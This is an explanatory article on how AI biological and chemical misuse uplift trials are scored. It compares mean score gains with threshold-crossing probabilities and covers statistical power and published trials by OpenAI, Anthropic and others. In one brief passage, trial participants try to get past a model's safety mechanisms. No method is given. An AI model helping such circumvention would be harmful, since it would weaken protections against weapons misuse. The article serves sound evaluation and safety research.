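# Threshold-crossing probability versus mean score gain in AI misuse uplift trials

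## What misuse uplift trials measure and how results are summed up

Misuse uplift trials are experiments that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, on tasks that stand in for steps towards a weapon. Most published trials concern biology. AI developers run or fund them to see how much a model adds, because one that merely repeats what a search engine already offers adds little danger. When experts grade weapon-related plans in these trials, a higher average grade may not mean that anyone has come closer to succeeding.

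The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that it would be highly unethical for a developer to test end to end whether its model can design and deploy a new weapon. Researchers test proxies instead, such as a written plan, a set of hard questions, or laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the large AI developers share safety findings, counts both text-based trials and "wet lab" trials, in which participants handle real materials, as uplift studies.

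### How a trial runs

A trial begins by recruiting participants, and this determines which group of people its result describes. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. All were US citizens or permanent residents, had passed a criminal background check and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices from the Boston area, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Many trials are far smaller. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), the developer's report published alongside the model, describes groups of eight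 to ten.

The researchers then randomly assign participants to arms, the groups that the trial compares. Random assignment means the arms should not differ systematically in skill or motivation, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model. One arm may still get better biologists by chance, which is a more serious worry with eight people than with eighty. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician randomize the participants and concealed the assignment list from the staff who ran the study.

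Both arms get the internet, and the AI arm also gets the model, usually in a version without safeguards that answers dangerous questions the public version would refuse. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the trial is supposed to find the most that the technology could contribute. With the public version, refusals also affect the result. OpenAI gave its experts a research-only GPT-4 that did not refuse, but gave its students the standard model, and the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safety mechanisms.

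Keeping AI away from the control arm is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, lists several reasons: search engines now have AI built in, participants can use a chatbot at home after hours, and participants who know each other talk. Each of these helps the control arm, which makes the model look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in their control arm still reported occasional use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) keeps the baseline fixed by measuring uplift against the tools people had in 2023.

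Participants work under time limits. They had a five-hour session for five written tasks in OpenAI's trial, up to two days for one long plan in the Claude Opus 4 trial, and 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in Active Site's. A real attacker has no such deadline, and also has a motive, which a paid volunteer may lack. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the right incentives may change performance dramatically.

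In text-based trials, an expert usually grades the work using a rubric, a scoring guide that gives points for the parts of a plan or task. OpenAI had one biosecurity expert grade each answer, a second confirm the grade, and a model check it again. The human graders did not know which arm an answer came from. This blinding limits the effect of graders' expectations about AI, but answers from the AI arm tended to be longer, which a grader might well notice. In laboratory trials, instruments can do much of the grading. Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from both arms before measuring them.

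An endpoint is an outcome the trial is designed to compare. A careful team also names one in advance as the primary endpoint, which it will treat as decisive. Otherwise, a team that measures a dozen outcomes can pick the most striking one afterwards.

### Scores, critical failures and finished work

Trials measure three kinds of outcome. A rubric score is the most sensitive, since it registers small improvements and gives every participant a number. But it doesn't capture how the parts of a plan depend on each other, so good marks on four steps can offset an error on the fifth that would make the whole plan fail. OpenAI partly guarded against this by giving participants who missed a basic step no points for the more advanced steps in the same category.

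Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which collects standards from medicine, psychology and economics, describes a case in which AI raises scores through fluent or wordy text. Such a trial measures only the increase in scores, not any change in ability.

A second kind of outcome is the number of critical failures, which are errors that would each make the whole plan fail, however well the rest of it scores. For one of its trials with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined a 96-point rubric with 18 checks for such errors. Unlike a total score, this count reflects the fact that a single error can make a plan fail. But it leaves out the quality of the rest of the plan and how hard each error would be to find and fix. A participant whose only critical error would be obvious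 at the first attempt gets the same count as one whose only critical error would be caught only by a specialist.

The third and simplest kind records whether the participant completed the task. This comes closest to what people worry about, but it doesn't capture partial progress. In an eight-week trial, someone who would have finished in week nine gets the same result as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues call this a critical limitation when few people finish, so they also recorded intermediate milestones.

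Setting a threshold turns any rubric score into a yes-or-no outcome. The threshold is the score or condition at which a plan or task counts as a success, and where to set it is a judgement. OpenAI used 8 out of 10 as its level of concern, although only a 10 on its scale stood for successful completion, and it also tried other cut-offs.

### From outcomes to a single number

Suppose a trial has ten people in each arm, a grading scale for plans from 0 to 100 and a threshold of 80. The control arm scores 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 60, 85 and 95, which averages 40. The AI arm scores 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 60, 60, 65 and 85, which averages 60.

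| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score gain, as a difference | 60 − 40 | 20 points |
| Mean score gain, as a ratio | 60 ÷ 40 | 1.5 |
| Threshold-crossing probability, control arm | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Threshold-crossing probability, AI arm | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Risk difference | 10% − 20% | −10 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 10% ÷ 20% | 0.5 |

The mean score gain is the average score in the AI arm minus the average in the control arm, though some reports divide the two instead. The threshold-crossing probability is the chance that a participant in a given arm reaches the threshold, and the share of participants who do is an estimate of it. If this probability is *p*₁ in the AI arm and *p*₀ in the control arm, the risk difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the risk ratio is *p*₁ / *p*₀. "Risk" is a term from medical statistics for the probability of an event, here a success.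 Some analyses compare odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), instead of probabilities, and the odds ratio in the example is about 0.44.

In this invented trial, the AI turned poor plans into middling ones but did not improve the best plans, so the average score rose by half while the share of successes fell by half. The fall in successes means little because it rests on a single person, which is often a problem when counting successes in small trials. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With ten people in each arm, power is low unless the share who succeed changes enormously. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state clearly what a trial had the power to show and what it did not, especially when the sample is small. Researchers can also rely less on statistics. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025),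 a pilot too small to give significant results, argues that watching how people work with an AI has value beyond testing hypotheses.

Ratios also need care because they don't show the underlying scores. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A ratio of about four would fit a rise from 5% to 20% as well as one from 20% to 80%. A high control score can also limit how large the ratio can get. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, looked at the Claude Opus 4 trial, where the control arm averaged 25% and Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as the mark of significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, so if scores stop at 100%, no model could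 reach the mark. When success is rare, a risk ratio can make a small change look large. A rise from one success in a thousand to three triples the rate but adds only a fifth of a percentage point.

Trials follow no settled convention about which of these measures to report. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares the earlier trials, which used measures including differences in means, ratios of averages, raw pass-or-fail counts and regression models. Two trials often have no measure in common, which makes their results hard to compare.

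### Success thresholds and capability thresholds

The word "threshold" has two easily confused uses in this field. Researchers set a success threshold for a trial and apply it to one participant's plan or task. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards, and it applies to the model as a whole.

Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons of a known kind with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of such weapons. Neither definition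 includes a score. A participant can pass a trial's success threshold without the model reaching CB-1, perhaps because the task was easy or because people in the control arm pass just as often.

To get from one to the other, a developer needs a cut-off for the trial's result. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic judged that the risk would stay acceptable if the ratio of average scores was 2.8 or less. In the later Mythos Preview trial, the cut-off was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The developer chooses how to summarize the results when it sets the cut-off, before anyone has collected any data. A cut-off on averages and a cut-off on the share of successes can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores, as they would in the invented trial above.

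An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required certain safeguards before the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold. Claude Opus 4 had a measured uplift of 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to the threshold to rule out that the model had passed it, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures. Based on this and other tests, the company released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

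Uplift trials are now used alongside automated tests and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier. It already treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, so what remains to be decided is mostly whether they have CB-2 capabilities. Much of the evidence for that decision still comes from small samples. An outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agreed with the company's conclusion but objected that it depended too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few human experts.

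There are three competing approaches to summing up a trial. The first is to count successes and report how the AI changes the probability that a participant reaches the threshold. The second is to keep the average score as the main result, because it uses information from every participant and a small trial can measure it with some precision. The third is to estimate a success curve, which gives the probability of real success at each score, and use it to convert each arm's scores into an expected success rate.

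## The case for counting successes

The argument for counting successes starts from where the harm comes from. Someone who gets most of the way to a working weapon and then fails usually harms nobody, so the danger of an AI model depends on how many more people it takes all the way. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a shared method for setting limits on AI risk, and they write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as a product:

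*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

The expected harm per year from an attack is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. For an attack with several phases, Anterola and colleagues calculate *P* by multiplying the probabilities of the phases, because every phase has to succeed. A model could increase any of the three quantities, for example by leading more people to try, but an uplift trial gives evidence mainly about *P*. If *N* and *h* stay the same, the extra harm is proportional to the risk difference and equals *N* × *h* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀), where *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the probabilities of success with and without AI. The average score isn't in the formula, so a gain of 20 points can't be translated into harm without estimating its effect on *P*.

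Crossing the threshold in a trial is not the same as succeeding in reality, of course. Suppose a fraction *a* of the people who cross would really succeed, and a fraction *b* of the people who fall short would succeed anyway. If *a* and *b* are the same in both arms, the trial's risk difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, translates into a real one:

*P*₁ − *P*₀ = (*a* − *b*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Even if only one in fifty of the people who cross the threshold would succeed in reality, a model that doubles the increase in crossings still doubles the extra harm. This argument is weakest in assuming that *a*, the chance of real success for people who cross, and *b*, the chance for people who don't, are each the same in both arms. A model that makes text more fluent could lift bad plans over the threshold, which would lower *a* in the AI arm. The real chance of success also probably rises gradually with the score,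 which would raise *b* in an arm full of good but insufficient plans. A success curve is one way to deal with this. There is also very little evidence about the real values of *a* and *b*. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biology and found the evidence insufficient to support one.

OpenAI used both summaries in its GPT-4 trial. Access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and by 0.25 for students. OpenAI also wanted to know whether access led to more answers good enough to be concerning. It wrote that its analysis of averages could not answer this, so it counted the answers at or above various cut-offs. At 7 and 8, experts did somewhat better with GPT-4 than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. At 9 and 10, four of the five tasks had too few answers for a useful comparison, so OpenAI had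 to count answers that fell short of success. Lowering the cut-off gives a trial more answers to count, but the argument from harm only works if people who reach the cut-off have a real chance of succeeding and people below it have very little.

Active Site's laboratory trial avoided this problem by counting finished work. Successes were rare there too. Four participants with AI (5.2%) succeeded, according to the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*.

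### Ten people and two models

Suppose ten people each write three plans, with no memory of the earlier ones: one with only the internet, one with Model X and one with Model Y. Experts grade each plan from 0 to 100, and the threshold for success is 80.

| Participant | Internet only | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 42 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 48 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 50 | 22 |
| 4 | 25 | 53 | 25 |
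| 5 | 30 | 57 | 30 |
| 6 | 34 | 60 | 34 |
| 7 | 41 | 64 | 41 |
| 8 | 55 | 70 | 57 |
| 9 | 74 | 75 | 83 |
| 10 | 78 | 79 | 86 |
| **Average** | 38.9 | 59.8 | 40.8 |
| **Number at 80 or above** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Two people with Model Y reach the threshold and nobody with Model X does, even though Model X's mean score gain is 20.9 points, eleven times Model Y's 1.9. Judged by mean gain, Model X is far more dangerous. But if the threshold is in the right place and neither of the two plans that reach it contains a critical failure, Model Y raises the probability of success from 0 to 20% and Model X adds nothing to expected harm.

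The individual rows show how this happens. Model X gave the eight weakest participants between 15 and 30 points each and the best two 1 point each. A model might do this if it explained textbook material well but couldn't solve any of the problems on which the best participants were stuck. Model Y added nothing to seven participants' scores, 2 points to another's, and 9 and 8 points to those of the best two. It might be very useful to someone with one specific problem left but useless to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The example assumes that a developer knows these effects exactly, although a real trial this small could not establish them.

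A rule based on averages would pick out the wrong model here. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, counts uplift as material only if an average rises by at least 10% of the scale and the results pass tests of statistical significance. On a scale from 0 to 100, Model X would meet the 10-point minimum and Model Y would fall far short of it.

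Besides awarding points, the Amazon framework asks experts to estimate the probability that each plan would lead to delivery of a weapon. The researchers compared the average estimate with how often real attempts have reached delivery. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but the lowest average estimates from the panels put the chance of delivery at 11% and 7% respectively. The objection to averaging points applies much less to averaging probabilities, because the result is an expected success rate, at least if the experts' estimates are reasonably accurate.

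Cut-offs on ratios have a similar problem. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* notes that it is unclear where Anthropic's fivefold cut-off for the Claude Opus 4 trial came from. A developer that accepted the argument from harm would derive its cut-off from the rise in successes it considered unacceptable. There is no general way to do this for a ratio of averages, because the same ratio can occur with many different numbers of successes.

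In a small trial, an average can misrepresent most of the participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by the AI developer Reflection, in which ten novices wrote a plan with Reflection's model Beam and ten others with a rival model, Kimi K3. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, a ratio of more than 16. But nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero. One person with Kimi scored 56, and without this person the Kimi average would have been about 1. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no internet-only group for comparison, but people who score zero with an AI can't have gained much from it. How worrying the score of 56 is depends on how close that plan was to one that would work, which neither the averages nor their ratio can show.

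Averages and success counts often agree. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on everyday digital work, counts a task as passed if the overall score is at least 85% and no part of the rubric scores below 3 out of 5. Across 1,463 runs of 19 systems, the rankings by average score and by pass rate had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But one system (Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol) came seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate. A few exceptions like this matter little in a long ranking, but an uplift trial may have only one comparison, and if that comparison is an exception, the conclusion is wrong.

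### How many people a gain takes across

The general rule follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a model adds the same gain, *δ* points, to everyone's score. Someone now reaches the threshold *T* if they would have scored at least *T* − *δ* without AI. So the new successes are exactly the people who would otherwise have scored between *T* − *δ* and *T*. Write *F*(*s*) for the share of people in the control arm who score below *s*, and *f*(*s*) for the density at *s*, meaning the share of people per point of score around *s*. Then

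*p*₁ − *p*₀ = *F*(*T*) − *F*(*T* − *δ*) ≈ *δ* × *f*(*T*)

The first step is exact, and the approximation holds when the gain is small enough that the density hardly changes over it. The threshold-crossing probability changes by about the gain times the density of participants at the threshold. If 4% of participants score within each one-point interval near the threshold, a 2-point gain moves about 8% of all participants across the threshold. The distribution of scores farther away doesn't affect this result.

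The ten people above show the same pattern, though the count changes in jumps. Adding 6 points to every internet-only score would take two people, those at 74 and 78, across the threshold. Quadrupling the gain to 24 points would add nobody, because the next highest score is 55.

This rule is long established in other fields. In education, Andrew Ho's *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (2007) explains that when a single-peaked set of scores moves steadily upwards, pupils cross a cut score at an increasing rate until the peak reaches it, and at a decreasing rate afterwards. In economics, Ravallion's *Growth Elasticities of Poverty Reduction* (2022) sets out the equivalent for poverty. If every income grows by a small fraction *g*, someone at the poverty line *z* gains *gz*, and the share of people in poverty falls by about *gz* × *f*(*z*), where *f*(*z*) is the density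 of incomes at the line. Rich people gain more money than this and the very poor gain less, but neither affects the result. So the gain can differ between people, and as long as those with similar scores gain similar amounts, it is enough to know the gain of people near the threshold.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with normal distributions (bell curves). The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the scores are. In this example, the threshold is 90.

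Suppose the threshold is a score of 90 and scores are normally distributed. If the average is 25 with an SD of 10, and a model raises it to 55, the threshold falls from 6.5 SDs above the average to 3.5. The share of people who cross it rises from practically zero to 0.02%, or about one person in 4,300. If the average is instead 85 with an SD of 5, and a model raises it to 88, the threshold falls from 1 SD above the average to 0.4, and the share who cross it rises from 15.9% to 34.5%. The second gain is a tenth the size of the first but produces about 800 times as many new successes.

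The approximation is reasonably accurate in the second case. The density at the threshold of 90 starts at 4.8% of people per point, so the approximation gives an increase of 14.5 percentage points for a 3-point gain. The true increase is 18.6 percentage points, because the density at the threshold rises as the peak of the curve moves towards it. For a 30-point gain, the approximation is useless and the exact version with *F* is needed.

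These results depend heavily on the threshold. Ho and Reardon point out in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories* that, with two normal curves of equal width, the difference in successes is largest when the threshold is halfway between the two averages. The 30-point gain that took almost nobody past a threshold of 90 would raise the share of successes from 7% to 93% if the threshold were 40.

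### Why schools dislike pass rates

Education researchers mostly regard this as a fault of pass rates. Ho found that Arizona's reading results between 2003 and 2005 rose by 1 percentage point or fell by 2, depending on which of three official cut scores was used. In Alabama, Ho and Reardon found that the gap between white and Black pupils narrowed by 5.5 percentage points at the lowest cut score and widened by more than 1 point at each of the two higher ones. They explain that more white pupils may have crossed the highest cut score because more of them started near it, so the wider gap there doesn't show that the best white pupils were pulling ahead.

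A 2008 opinion piece in Education Week describes a school system where eighth-graders' average score rose while the share who were proficient fell by 0.9 percentage points. In fifth grade, the proficient share rose by 9.5 points. The piece warns that a pass rate can rise sharply when a small number of children gain just enough points to clear the cut score.

A pass rate may be a good measure of danger in a misuse trial because it depends so much on the few people near the cut score. Someone who goes from 40 to 60 still can't build a weapon, but someone who goes from 78 to 86 perhaps can. The same dependence is a serious defect in a school, where a teacher is responsible for the whole class and a pupil who goes from 40 to 60 has learned something.

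This reply depends on the threshold being somewhere near the point where plans start to work. School cut scores are largely conventional, but graders in a misuse trial can try to judge whether a plan would work, which is a matter of fact even if nobody can safely test it. If the researchers instead choose the threshold to get a convenient number of successes, or choose it after seeing the scores, all the education researchers' objections to pass rates apply to the trial too.

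The rule also makes it risky to judge a model by results from people who were never close to succeeding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already very capable. It adds that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when such a group also has specialist staff and advanced facilities. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. Two groups with the same 3-point mean gain can have very different numbers of new successes, and the combined average, also 3 points, would not show the difference.

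### Where the normal curve fails

A normal curve has no upper or lower limit, but rubric scores run only from 0 to 100. This hardly matters when the average is 88 and the SD is 5, because the curve puts only 0.8% of people above 100. It matters a great deal when scores pile up at one end, as they did in the Beam trial, where 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. A normal curve with the Kimi group's average and spread would put about a third of the group below zero. It would also give each person about a 1 in 400 chance of scoring 56 or more, though one of the ten members scored that high.

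A uniform gain is also impossible near the top of a bounded scale. A participant at 98 out of 100 cannot gain 3 points, so a model that helps good participants will raise the average score less than it would on a longer scale. The count of successes is unaffected because that participant has already crossed the threshold.

Mixed groups are another problem. Suppose 90% of participants are novices who average 25 with an SD of 10, and 10% have relevant training and average 85 with an SD of 5. About 1.6% of the group will score above 90, nearly all of them trained. A single normal curve with the same overall average and spread would give 0.2%, too low by a factor of eight.

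According to Ho and Reardon, real test scores rarely satisfy the assumption of normal curves with equal spread. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality* (2026), which covers 504 sets of test data, found that changing the assumed shape of the ability distribution, with everything else about a test held fixed, made almost no difference to the test's overall reliability (a median change of 0.002). The change tended to affect people's estimated scores most in the tails, and the study recommends checking the assumption wherever a decision depends on a cut score. An assumption that barely affects an average can therefore give a badly wrong figure for the share of people above a high threshold. The normal examples help show why the rule works, but the number of successes in a real trial should come from counting the people who crossed the threshold.

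### Gains that an average misses, and gains that don't matter

A model can increase the number of successes without changing the average score. Suppose scores average 70 with an SD of 10, and the threshold is again 90. About 2.3% of people cross. Now suppose a model helps some people and misleads others, so that the average stays at 70 but the SD rises to 15. The share who cross rises to 9.1%, four times as many. A model would have to raise everyone's score by 6.7 points to get the same increase with the spread unchanged.

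Individual scores need to change quite a lot for this to happen. If the model's effect on a person is unrelated to their existing skill, the effects would need a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a typical participant would gain or lose about 8 to 11 points. The losses don't cancel out the gains in the number of successes because most of the people the model misleads would have failed anyway. For example, a participant who drops from 65 to 50 lowers the mean but doesn't change the number of successes.

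Ravallion gives the matching result for poverty. Greater inequality reduces the share of people in poverty when the average income is below the poverty line, because it lifts some people over the line, and raises that share when the average is above it. By the same reasoning, on hard tasks, where most people fail, a model with uneven effects is more dangerous than its average effect suggests, and on easy tasks it is less dangerous.

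There is some evidence that models can make plans worse as well as better. In the Amazon study, some participants used the model to write a plan from scratch, and others used it to revise a plan they had already written. In at least one domain, writing and revising showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. These are group averages, so they don't show that the model widened the spread of individual scores, as the example requires. To check that, readers would need the trial to report the spread of scores in each arm. In the ten-person example, Model X cuts the SD from 23 to 12 and Model Y raises it to 26.

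Score gains among participants already above the threshold don't change the number of successes. In the earlier invented trial, raising the two successful control participants from 85 and 95 to 100 would increase that arm's average by 2 points, slightly more than Model Y did, without adding a success. A better plan might still do more damage if it worked, but that would be a change in *h*, which a score for plan completeness isn't meant to measure.

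### Gains below the threshold and the next model

A defender of averages could reply that Model X moved nearly everyone closer to 80, so a smaller further gain would take them across. If the next model added 20 points to everyone's Model X score, five of the ten people would cross the threshold, compared with only two if it added 20 points to their internet-only scores.

The normal example makes the reply look even stronger. The gain from 25 to 55 produced one success in 4,300 people, but an equal gain from 55 to 85 would bring the share who cross to 31%. A developer that counted only successes would see almost none with one generation of models and nearly a third of participants succeeding with the next, even though the average rose 30 points each time. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists such non-linear effects among the limits of tests of this kind,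 because scores tend to rise predictably but the consequences of crossing a capability threshold may not be predictable. Participants can also sometimes cover the remaining distance without a new model. Someone who has reached 79 when the trial ends might get to 80 with another day's work.

Counting only successes gives too little warning when a developer is tracking a series of models. A large rise in scores below the threshold is a reason to test the next model sooner and to prepare safeguards before anyone crosses it.

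Model X's higher average does not make it the more dangerous of the two today, because Model Y has already produced successes, while any from Model X would depend on a successor that doesn't exist yet. The average isn't a very good forecast either. Whether the next model gets people over the threshold depends on whether it can help those already in the 70s, and Model X raised the two people there by only one point each. If its successor has the same limitation, everyone could end up just below 80 with no successes. Six people at 40 and four at 89.5 would also average 59.8, and those four would already have crossed the threshold. To forecast successes, a developer would do better to count the people just short of the threshold. With Model X, five people scored between 60 and 79, compared with two in the internet-only group.

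## The case for keeping the average score

A small trial can often measure an average score fairly well, but it can hardly measure a success rate. Many uplift trials have only about ten people in each arm, and the tasks are so hard that often nobody succeeds. This is a practical reason to prefer the average score, even for someone who accepts that harm comes from successes.

### What zero out of ten means

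Suppose ten people write plans with a model's help and none of them reaches the threshold. If each person's true chance of success is *p*, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If none of 10 people succeed, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). With eight people, the bound is 31%. A trial would need 59 people and no successes to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

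Comparing two arms is harder still. If a model raised the success rate from zero to 20%, about one trial in nine with ten people per arm would end with no successes in either arm. If all ten people in the control arm fail, at least five of the ten people with AI must succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, the usual test for small counts.

### How many people each measure needs

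Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% statistical power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model has no effect. For a comparison of averages, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the gain in SDs, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. A gain of half an SD needs about 63 people per arm.

For a comparison of success rates, the formula is

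*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Suppose scores follow a normal curve and the threshold is two SDs above the control average, so 2.3% of the control arm succeeds. A model that adds half an SD to everyone's score raises this to 6.7%. A trial needs about 343 people per arm to detect that change, more than five times as many as it needs to detect the same gain by comparing average scores.

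| What the trial compares | Control arm succeeding | AI arm succeeding | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | – | – | 63 |
| Successes, threshold at the control average | 50% | 69% | 100 |
| Successes, threshold 1 SD above it | 15.9% | 30.9% | 122 |
| Successes, threshold 2 SDs above it | 2.3% | 6.7% | 343 |
| Successes, threshold 3 SDs above it | 0.13% | 0.62% | 2,500 |

Counting how many participants cross a threshold requires a larger sample than comparing average scores. The difference is modest for an easy task and very large for a hard one, and weapon-related tasks are supposed to be hard. Active Site's laboratory trial, one of the largest so far, had 153 participants. That is enough to detect a half-SD gain in the average score, but less than a quarter of the number needed to detect the same gain by counting participants who cross a threshold two SDs above the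 mean.

These figures favor the average because they assume that the model helps everyone equally. In the invented example with ten people and two models, Model Y raised the average by only 1.9 points but took two people over the threshold. A trial with separate arms would need more than 2,600 people per arm to detect that effect by comparing averages, but only about 40 by counting successes. The count is more sensitive when a model helps only the few people who are already close to the threshold, but the average is more sensitive when a model raises most people's scores, and researchers don't know in advance which kind of model they have.

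### What pass or fail throws away

Medical statisticians have argued for decades against turning measurements into two groups. The best-known short version of the argument is *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006). Altman and Royston point out that splitting a measurement at the median reduces power by as much as throwing away a third of the data, which they call inadvisable when studies already tend to be too small. The table shows a similar loss when the threshold is at the control average, where 100 people give as much information as 63 would with the full scores. With the threshold two SDs above that average, the split wastes about four fifths of the data.

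A split also treats people just above and just below the threshold as very different, even though their scores are similar. If the threshold is 80, a plan that scores 79 fails, just like one that scores 5. Grading errors make this worse. If those errors have an SD of 5 points, a plan that deserves 78 will score 80 or more about a third of the time, and a plan that deserves 82 will fall short just as often. Averaging over ten plans reduces the error to about 1.6 points, but a single grading error can change the conclusion when a count depends on two or three people.

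Altman and Royston warn against trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the difference between groups and often produces a significant result by chance. Naming the threshold in advance avoids this problem but doesn't restore the lost statistical power.

Most of this literature is about splitting a measurement that predicts an outcome, such as a blood test, while an uplift trial would split the outcome itself. The loss of information is much the same in both cases. The bigger difference is that weapons plans do fall into two natural groups, those that would work and those that would fail, whereas Altman and Royston see no good reason, in general, to think that a measurement has two such groups behind it. But a rubric score of 80 is only a guess at where that division lies, and a plan scoring 79 probably has nearly the same chance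 of working as one scoring 81.

Defenders of pass rates could also say that a developer has to make a yes-or-no decision. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, says that statistical analysis doesn't require categories even though decisions do. A developer can set a cut-off for the average score of a whole arm, as Anthropic did in 2025, without first sorting each participant into success or failure.

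### Anthropic's acquisition-plan trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The participants came from outside Anthropic, through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. The groups with AI access used Claude without safeguards, including its modes for longer reasoning and for research. All participants could use any software but got no hints on which tools to use. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

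| Arm | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan had critical failures, so all three success counts are zero if a successful plan is one without a critical failure.

The averages are far more informative. If the plus-or-minus figures are SDs, Opus 4's gain of 38 points is nearly three SDs, which a trial of this size would almost certainly detect. Sonnet 4's gain of 17 points is about 1.4 SDs, which a trial with 8 to 10 people per arm has a 75% to 85% chance of detecting. Deloitte also applied its updated rubric to the earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gave a ratio of 1.53. The three ratios rise with the models' general ability, as expected. The results may overstate the gap between the two newer models, though, because the Sonnet 4 group used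 an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

If Anthropic had relied on the count instead, it couldn't have ruled out a serious danger from either model and would have had no grounds for treating them differently. With 8 to 10 people per arm, each zero is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% to 31%, depending on the arm's size. Anthropic used the averages along with its other tests. It released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which has stronger protections against misuse and theft, and kept Sonnet 4 at the level below. I think this is the best argument for the average in any published trial, even though nobody in the trial came up with a plan that would work.

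### Decision levels that no score could reach

Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 as the limit of acceptable risk, and a ratio of 5 or a raw gain of 0.8 as the mark of significant additional risk. These numbers came from a threat analysis of what attackers might do and how much a model could help them. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that text-based trials are substantially weaker stand-ins for real attacks, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It still used similar levels for the text scores, to be conservative.

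Carrying the levels over probably changed what they meant. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic describes estimating how often whole attacks would succeed with and without a model. A success rate can rise fivefold, for example from 1% to 5%. But as Ho and Berg noticed, a fivefold rise from the control average of 25% would have needed a score above 100%. A raw gain of 0.8 would have needed one too. So if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the level for significant risk, however dangerous it was.

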